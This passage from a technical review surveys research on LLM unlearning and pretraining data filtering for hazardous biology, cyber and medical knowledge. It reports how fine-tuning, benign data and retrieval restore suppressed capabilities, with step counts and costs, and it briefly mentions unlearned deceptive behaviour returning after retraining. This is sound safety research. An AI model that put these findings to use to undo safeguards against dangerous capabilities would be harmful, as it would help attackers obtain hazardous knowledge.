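Gradient difference, described earlier, raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Its weakness is that nothing stops the training once the model is reduced to guessing. On a question with four options, guessing gives the right answer a probability of 25% and a loss of about 1.4. The objective improves further if the probability drops to 1%, but a model can avoid the right answer that reliably only if its weights still depend on which answer is right. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a sign of this. After gradient difference, answers read from some of the model's later layers were right about 20% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

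RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used exam of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the exam does not publish the knowledge itself. RMU minimizes

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − original h(retain text)‖²

where h is the network's activity at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. On forget-set text, later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the question. On other text, the second term keeps the activity as it was.

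For the third method, Deeb and Roger wrote out every wrong option for each exam question as a plain statement and trained the model on all of these statements. This lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did.

### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

information in the weights = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty left once the weights are known

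If the World Health Organization is equally likely to have been founded in 1948 or 1949, the uncertainty about the year is one bit. If a model's weights let someone pick the right year 90% of the time, the weights contain at least 0.53 bits about it. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights contain zero bits about it. This definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

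Nobody can calculate this figure directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Training on T should not teach the model anything about V. But it can undo a general tendency to answer badly, and if only that tendency kept the model from stating the facts in V, they will return.

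Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. Four groups (628 questions) made up T, and the fifth made up V. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from the MMLU exam, and WMDP questions from which the researchers had removed those that shared information. They unlearned the facts as plain text but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that damaging the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions would not count as unlearning. They limited the unlearning so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

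Their main measure compares the unlearned model with the original after the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T ÷ original model's accuracy on V after training on T

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three datasets. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone would score 25%. For example, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57% after fine-tuning, or about 80% of the original's margin over guessing.

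Fine-tuning on T brought back most of the event dates even after the researchers applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. The need to preserve other abilities therefore does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

### Why the facts were hidden and not relearned

The result would mean little if a model could infer the facts in V from those in T. To test this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, took a model that had not been trained on any of them, and fine-tuned it on the birthdays in T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They could not run the same control for the pretraining facts, because that would require a Llama 3 that had never been trained on them. For those facts, the independence of T and V depends on how the questions were chosen. It is most convincing for dates and least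 convincing for MMLU, where a model might answer some business questions using general knowledge it had kept.

They also tested a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, compared with 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on T quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

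A failure to recover V is weaker evidence, because a method could hide each fact separately, and undoing the hiding for T would then do nothing for V. The test also works only for facts, because nobody can divide an ability such as writing code into two halves that don't help with each other.

Results differed for facts taught by fine-tuning. When the whole model had been fine-tuned on the random birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model scored about 98%, a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 32%, so there is little sign that any knowledge of them remained after these two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. Researchers often test unlearning on invented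 facts they have just taught a model, which could make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

### Harmless data that brings knowledge back

Benign relearning is the return of unlearned material after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel but reproduced it after training on generic descriptions of the characters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed.

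In an earlier benchmark, fine-tuning on related topics brought back the most unlearned facts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about the books.

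They suspected that sentence form mattered more, and tested this with 200 fictitious authors. They trained models on facts about all of them, made the models unlearn ten, and then tested whether further training would restore answers to questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" Some models trained on other questions about the same authors, and others on full-name questions about different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, training on the same-author questions recovered nothing, but training on the full-name questions brought the names back after a few updates.

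This is surprising because the same-author material included the missing names, for example in the statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A likely explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the pattern "the author's full name is", which all the forget-set answers shared, and fine-tuning on other authors restored it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced the recovery in their tests. However, the authors in the data were invented, so Deeb and Roger's warning about facts taught by fine-tuning also applies here.

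Harmless data does not always have this effect. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on indirect material recovered little, and a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text recovered the most. With one common training algorithm, no model in these experiments recovered anything, including one that had never seen the forget set and should have been able to learn from it, so that setting could not have detected hidden knowledge.

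### Why reversal is cheap

One explanation is that unlearning changes how a model processes a question more than what its weights store. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three models, removing words from questions one at a time to see which ones the answer depended on. For questions about news articles, models relied on the same key words as before unlearning in 70% of cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of cases where they had apparently forgotten the answer. Changing only the prompt brought back about half of the forgotten news answers, so those answers must still have been in the weights. This gap in key words was much smaller on WMDP (24% against 18%), perhaps because multiple-choice questions limit how large it can be.

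Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined the network's internal activity to find out why unlearned facts return. At any layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers, but most of its variation between texts lies along a few directions, which they call dominant components. They call the rest minor components. They found that unlearning mostly moves the activity along the dominant components, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the minor components lasted better.

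They derived an approximate formula for this, treating the network as linear:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance along the direction × training steps)

Suppose c times the variance is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one. The dominant directions are also the ones that many texts share, which would explain why training on T affects V.

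In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how quickly further training can reverse unlearning. They used several methods to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn dangerous biology, then trained it to recover that knowledge. The last three methods in this table are designed to resist such training. NPO-SAM searches for weights that tolerate small changes, RepNoise adds noise to the network's representation of harmful material, and TAR trains the model against simulated tampering.

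| Method | WMDP biology score after unlearning | Steps of retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 63% |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 70 | 62% |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 43 | 63% |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 63% |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 64% |

These figures are for one ordinary step size. With the smallest step size tested, TAR still scored only 31% after 510 steps, so a developer who tested only that size would have thought TAR durable. Gradient difference took longer to reverse than RMU, but a delay of 40 steps has little practical value. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also found that gradient difference generally held up better than RMU against retraining on the same subject.

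Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, including their own. The extra work needed to restore the original speed grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

### Attempts at more durable unlearning

A model may fail to relearn removed facts because unlearning damaged it more broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) put 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model through the same retraining. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the WMDP questions. Some of the versions that regained little had also lost their general abilities, so their resistance to relearning doesn't show that the unlearning was durable. Any claim of durability should therefore include a check that the model still works.

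Xiao and colleagues' remedy is minor-component unlearning, which subtracts the dominant components from the network's activity before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with an existing method that disrupts the output of the network's MLPs, and with a technique called CIR that filters dominant directions out of the gradient. They then ran the T and V test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%:

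| Method | Score on V after unlearning | Score on V after training on T |
|---|---|---|
| MLP disruption alone | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With minor-component unlearning | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The combination left the model not far above guessing, with almost no loss of general ability (64.7% on MMLU, down from 65.1%). But most of the gain came from CIR, and minor-component unlearning alone did little. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the dominant directions with the same number of random ones as a control, the score after training on T was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. On the biology questions, the difference was much smaller, with the full combination scoring 26.4% and the random version 29.7%. These results concern facts that the fine-tuning did not include, so they are weak evidence of how quickly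 someone could teach the model the subject again from a textbook.

Gradient sealing tries to block that kind of teaching. In many language models, a signal inside each MLP passes through a gate whose output barely changes when its input, u, is strongly negative. The gradient that reaches the weights behind the gate is proportional to the gate's slope at u. For the usual gate function, the slope is 0.5 at u = 0 and about −0.0004 at u = −10, so weights behind a strongly negative gate hardly change during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, briefly trained a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to see which gates opened, then trained the original to keep those gates negative on such material.

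After 125 steps of retraining on different biology documents, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 65.4% for a model without any defence. An RMU model scored 34.8% in the same test, but Rosati and colleagues restored another RMU model to 63% in 30 steps. The two groups used different models and training material, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the RMU model's low score after 125 steps suggests that the retraining was too mild to distinguish a durable defence from a fragile one.

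Sealing did worse at preventing a model from learning facts it had never known. Li and colleagues sealed models using some facts about fictitious authors, then trained them on other facts about the same authors. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 92.9 on a measure of how readily it reproduced the answers, compared with 90.9 without sealing. The score fell to 45.1 when they sealed the model using the same facts it was later trained on, but a developer is unlikely to know in advance exactly which facts an attacker will use.

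Even a defence that works at first may fail suddenly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one model that had undergone hardened unlearning of deceptive behaviour gave deceptive answers about 4% of the time after relearning from ten examples, and about 85% of the time after 25.

### Distillation into a fresh network

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test whether a model that behaves perfectly after unlearning has actually lost the capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two almost exactly agreed.

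The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle when both were fine-tuned on it. A student that started from random weights and copied the same oracle learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in models that could still add and subtract. Two models can therefore behave identically but relearn at very different speeds, because one still contains the old mechanism.

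A developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The teacher could still relearn Korean quickly, but a student trained from fresh weights to copy it could not. This fits the hypothesis that training tends not to build what it does not reward, because the student inherits no Korean from its starting weights and can learn little from the teacher's outputs. Success depends on how thoroughly the skill is suppressed in those outputs. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones. Its student resisted relearning less than the student of a better teacher, which got 1.3% of the forbidden problems and 80% of the permitted ones right.

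Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Nothing changes when α is zero, and the network starts from scratch when α and β are both one. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more compute. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

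The method worked less well on dangerous knowledge. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training corpus. That is plausible, but until someone tries a longer repair, the strong result has been shown only for small models and skills that are easy to separate.

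### Retraining can select a new feature

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved that removing a forget set that makes up a tiny share of the training data can make retraining select a feature that the original model never had.

Their proof uses a small network that sorts examples into two classes with the help of two clues. One is a shortcut, a single number that always indicates the right class. The other is whether two further numbers have the same sign. This sign clue gives the right class in the retain set and the wrong class in the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues scaled the numbers so that the two effects cancel. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the sign clue has a strength of 0.01 in each retained example and −0.99 in each forgotten one:

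0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A network trained on all the data learns the shortcut but not the sign clue, because the forget set and the remaining data have opposite effects on the sign clue that cancel out. A network retrained without the forget set does learn the sign clue, which eventually becomes so strong that the shortcut is negligible by comparison.

Unlearning that starts from the full model has to learn the sign clue from scratch. Training on the forget set with random labels does not achieve this. In the long run, the shortcut remains (1 − 0.01) ÷ (2 × 0.01), or about 50, times as strong as the feature that retraining would have selected. Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not change that ratio. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance as retraining, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

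The exact cancellation is artificial, so the theorem does not show how often this happens in practice. Dolgova and colleagues looked for something similar in image classifiers after removing 20 of 100 classes. Retraining weakened some features and strengthened others. None of eight unlearning methods came close to reproducing these changes, although most did well on standard tests. When the networks' features were reused to recognize flowers, the retrained network got 90.3% right, while one unlearned with random labels got 75.5%. For another method, adding the missing features closed most of the gap with the retrained network, but adding random features did not.

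Retraining can therefore give a model its own way to compensate, much as BERT developed another strategy when its grammar heads could not form. If an unlearned model lacks this route, forgetting more does not bring it closer to the retrained model.

### Whether capability removal is unlearning

These findings support reserving the word "unlearning", as Yoon, Jun and No do, for methods that aim to match a retrained model. Most work on dangerous capabilities instead aims to make the model perform badly on certain tasks, which they call capability suppression. WMDP, for example, provides a test that the model should fail, but doesn't specify training documents whose influence should be removed.

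One example is a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. The model may stop reproducing those solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. If a model retrained without the solutions would be just as good, unlearning should leave the improvement alone. Otherwise, real unlearning has to remove it too, however useful it is.

Yoon, Jun and No argue that when retraining a leading model for comparison is too expensive, researchers can use a smaller retrained model or an earlier checkpoint, as long as they state what it stands in for. They accept that stopping a model from giving dangerous answers, which may be a safety team's main goal, is worthwhile, but they say this aim needs its own name and tests.

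The strict definition of unlearning can be too weak for dangerous knowledge. A model retrained without the forget set may still answer a question about its contents if the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, and by that definition a perfectly unlearned model should answer it too. Making a model ignorant of a subject requires finding all the training text that contains information about it.

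## Biology and medicine filtered out of pretraining text

Data filtering is meant to remove text about a subject before training begins. Two studies tested this by training language models from scratch with and without a filter. One filter removed documents related to biological weapons, and the other removed individual medical words. In both studies, filtered models took longer to retrain than models that had learned the subject and then lost it, but they still learned it once given the missing text.

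### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built their filter from 24,453 scientific papers that accompany the WMDP biology exam. Like the exam, the papers are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. A language model picked out technical terms from the papers, and the group kept 6,178 terms that are uncommon in other text. The full filter has two stages:

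1. Search each document for the terms. Keep it if it contains fewer than two of them, as about 92% of documents do.
2. Pass the remaining documents to a small classifier, which judges whether they are really about the unwanted topics.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier keeps many of the harmless ones from being removed. Running both stages on the whole corpus added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

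The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material with more science. Their "strong" filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter was equally strict in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, so any worse performance by a filtered model was not due to shorter training.

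### What the filtered models knew

A model can score above chance on the WMDP exam without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the questions when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions. They also ran a completion test, in which the model never sees the options side by side and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Guessing scores about 25% on either test.

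| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the completion test, and their general ability hardly changed. But on multiple choice, the weakly filtered model kept half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. It may have learned some answers from documents the filter missed, worked them out from general biology, or just been good at eliminating options.

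Two other results suggest that filtering eliminated the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the models' internal activity that would bring out correct answers. They raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores this way but had little success on the completion test. They also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false versions of the WMDP papers, which often raised the filtered models' scores. False papers should not teach correct facts, so they suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

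### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To simulate an attacker, the group then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking adds a small set of weights to a finished model and trains them so that text on the forbidden subject produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before.

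*Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, reports that all the models improved. The filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end, while the circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering's advantage over such methods is more than tenfold.

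A second attack trained the models only on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking failed again, even though the articles were not about the forbidden subject. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is the study's best evidence that further training does not rebuild the knowledge without the missing data. By the logic of Deeb and Roger's test, any hidden knowledge should have returned. However, training on Wikipedia articles on every subject is a weak test. Training on general biology with the forbidden topics left out would have tested more directly whether a model can fill the gap from related knowledge.

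The main attack took 17 hours on two processors. Pretraining one model took about 15,600 processor-hours, so the experiment shows only that relearning takes more than roughly 0.2% of the computing time used for pretraining. At a rental price of 3 dollars per processor-hour, the attack would cost about 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and exam cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. An attacker doesn't need the exam, but papers on truly dangerous methods may be much harder to collect than the substitutes in these datasets.

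EleutherAI describes the result as tamper resistance and not tamper robustness, because it doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

### Missing knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered model scored close to chance on its own, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A search tool that found the right paper would have the same effect. The model's weights don't change in this case, so the knowledge is lost again when the abstract is removed from the prompt.

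Circuit breaking did better on this test because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information came from. Adding it to a filtered model also gave more protection against prompts with 16 worked examples and against disturbances to the model's internal activity. But no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question, probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplies what the filter had left out.

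O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that retrieval gives an attacker little extra help, because someone with a search tool can read the relevant paper without a model. This argument was reasonable for chatbots that answer single questions, but it is weaker for current agents, because they can carry out long technical tasks and much of their value lies in applying what they find.

### Filtering single tokens

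A document filter keeps or discards whole pages, so it leaves behind stray fragments like the ones from which GPT-2 picked up French. In Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of all documents as medical, so at least 59% contained some medical tokens and stayed in. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical, and the filter would discard those too.

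Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Tokens next to a labelled one needed to activate the features only weakly, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

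They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using both loss masking and token removal, a stricter method that replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with a slight loss in biology and no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine.

The models' free-form answers suggest that they really lacked medical knowledge. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. The loss-masking model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Both models had plenty of general knowledge, but they used it to produce fluent answers that made no sense.

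### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's headline figure compares the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

compute slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering slowed it by a factor of about 30. An unfiltered model would need less than one processor-hour of training to be as good at medicine as a model trained for 7,000 processor-hours with token removal, and about 233 processor-hours to match one trained for the same time with document filtering.

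The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, under the usual rule that compute grows with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore implies a comparison with an unfiltered model smaller than any in the main series, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the data.

The slowdown grew with model size because medical loss fell more steeply with scale in unfiltered models than in filtered ones. The filtered models still improved slightly at medical text as they grew, even without the tokens the classifier had marked. This improvement could have come from medical tokens the classifier missed, or from getting better at predicting English in general. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and neither is compensation in the strict sense.

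### Returning the medical text

The slowdown does not measure how hard it is to undo the filter. Someone who fine-tunes on medical papers gives the model concentrated material, and the model already knows English and a good deal of biology. Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning comparison with RMU measures that directly, and it covered document filtering and loss masking as well as token removal:

| Method at 1.8 billion parameters | Compute slowdown in pretraining | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
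|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | About 30 | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking | Not compared here | 3 times |
| Token removal | More than 7,000 | 13 times |

A 30-fold slowdown in pretraining therefore gave only 50% more protection than an unlearning method known to be fragile. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the knowledge, whichever method had removed it. This share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size. Larger filtered models were further behind on medicine but needed proportionally less training to recover, perhaps because they had more general knowledge to build on.

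Document filtering beat circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten in one study and RMU by a factor of 1.5 in the other. The studies also used different filters and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues report a single attack step size, between 15 and 50 times smaller than the ones that worked best for Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues' models were larger, and larger models often need smaller steps, so the step sizes are not directly comparable. Still, a slow attack would make any filter look more durable. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing a subject during pretraining, tunes the attacker's step size, as Rathi and Radford did.

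The filter was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through training. They suggest that a developer could train a filtered model first and add the sensitive material later for trusted users, which would be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. However, an attacker with enough money and the same data could also add the material back.

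Maiwald and colleagues describe a similar recovery of abilities in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back.

### Imprecise filters and lost knowledge

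Sceptics of filtering argue that a narrow filter does too little and a broad one removes knowledge that biologists need. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic removed harmful documents from pretraining data, which lowered a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so two thirds of the margin over guessing remained. Scores on standard tests of other abilities did not drop significantly.

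O'Brien and colleagues got further by discarding much more text. A random sample of their keywords includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and the strong filter excluded any document containing two or more keywords. The small change in MMLU suggests that the model kept its general academic knowledge, but it is little evidence of how useful the model would be to a virologist. They reply that better classifiers are achievable with more engineering. For hosted models, they also suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. The model's ability to use retrieved information, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering, would then be an advantage.

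Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine. But it depends heavily on accurate labels, and randomly flipping even a small share of them made it much less effective. Rathi and Radford's remedy is to filter too aggressively and rely on a large model to learn the harmless material from what remains. This brought the models closer to the right balance as they grew, but it also made them worse at everything at the sizes tested.

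Deciding what to remove is a more basic difficulty. The classifiers look for text about a subject, but some text may improve a dangerous skill without being about that subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, and also that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples the filter misses. A model that reasons well enough might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. Neither study's models were large enough to test that, and current leading models are far more capable.

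Filtering could also leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. The evidence on this favours token filtering. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and was no more likely to refuse other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model learned to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

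Filtering seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for changing general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. If so, filtering out toxic text removes little of what a model needs to behave badly.

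### What developers say about their filters

OpenAI wrote in its documentation for the open-weight model gpt-oss that it had filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). It reused filters from an earlier model. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also mentioned filtering by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep such details secret because of competition and copyright risks.

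Anthropic's later *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants versions with and without knowledge of a subject must train two models. The company has been studying removable modules as an alternative, but says some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed cyber-related data from both pretraining and the later reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

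None of these statements rules out the capability returning after fine-tuning. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for maximum capability in biology, which suggests that it did not rely on the filter alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on the hacking test than its predecessor even before anyone retrained it, so other improvements had more than made up for the missing data.

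## Skills withheld from training and later returned

The filtering studies don't measure how much of a missing subject a model learns from the rest of its training data, or how much less data it then needs to learn the subject than a new network would. Marosi and Antal measured both in November 2026. Many of their models learned chess, where a program can check exactly which moves are legal. Others learned the board game Othello, nested brackets, web text or SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. The largest model had 7 billion parameters.

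### Target thinning

A chess model reads a game as a list of moves and predicts each next move. In about 7% of the training positions, the player to move was in check, which means their king was under attack and they had to move it, capture the attacker or block its path. In target thinning, the developer counts only a chosen share f of these positions in the loss. The developer applies loss masking to the rest, so the model still reads those replies to check but is not trained to predict them. The model is fully supervised at f = 1 and never-supervised at f = 0.

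Marosi and Antal scored the skill as follows:

competence = probability on legal replies ÷ (probability on legal replies + probability on moves that leave the king in danger)

The competence score also depends on a model's general strength at chess, which varies with its size and training time. Models were therefore compared at equal background loss, when they predicted all the other moves equally well. Any remaining difference in competence should then come from the missing targets. As a check, dropping the same number of targets at random caused no delay.

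Models with 9.7 million parameters, trained with 10% of the targets kept, reached a competence of 0.70 only after their background loss had fallen by a further 0.40. The delay was similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Discarding whole games that contained a check, as a document filter would, caused a delay 78% to 87% as large as thinning the targets to the same share.

### How much the rest of the data contributes

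A model that keeps 10% of the targets learns more than 10% of the skill, because other positions teach some of it. Marosi and Antal call this contribution corpus support, τ, and measure it in units of what the skill's own targets add. At a single position, thinning changes the log odds of a legal reply by

ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

The odds here are the probability on legal replies divided by the probability on unsafe moves. The derivation treats each prediction as a weighted average of training examples that look alike to the model. The skill's own targets have weight f and always favour legal replies. The other examples have a fixed weight and favour some legal moves and some unsafe ones. All the unsafe probability therefore comes from the other examples, and the odds rise in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1. The value of τ follows from comparing a never-supervised model with a fully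 supervised one:

τ / (1 + τ) = odds at f = 0 ÷ odds at f = 1

In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 to about 0.015 at 1.85. For a model that keeps a tenth of the targets, the shift is

- early in training: ln(0.25 / 1.15) = −1.53
- later in training: ln(0.115 / 1.015) = −2.18

The model's odds of a legal reply are 4.6 times lower early on, and 8.8 times lower later, than those of a fully supervised model at the same background loss. The overall score changes by only about 0.6 of this shift in log-odds, or roughly −0.9 and −1.3, because it pools all positions and the shift hardly affects positions where the model is already almost certain.

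The formula predicted the scores of 15 thinned chess models with a typical error of 0.039 in log odds, without using any of those models to set τ. Leaving τ out raised the error to 0.92. For 7-billion-parameter models whose training kept 30% of the targets stating a country's capital, the error was 0.14, less than half the difference between two training runs. The errors were larger for other skills, at 0.26 to 0.80 for five of them and 1.7 for closing brackets.

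Even in chess, the derivation may not describe what happens inside the network. It gives each position its own τ, but using those separate values raised the error from 0.039 to 0.20. The formula describes the average better than it describes single predictions.

### Chess without any checks

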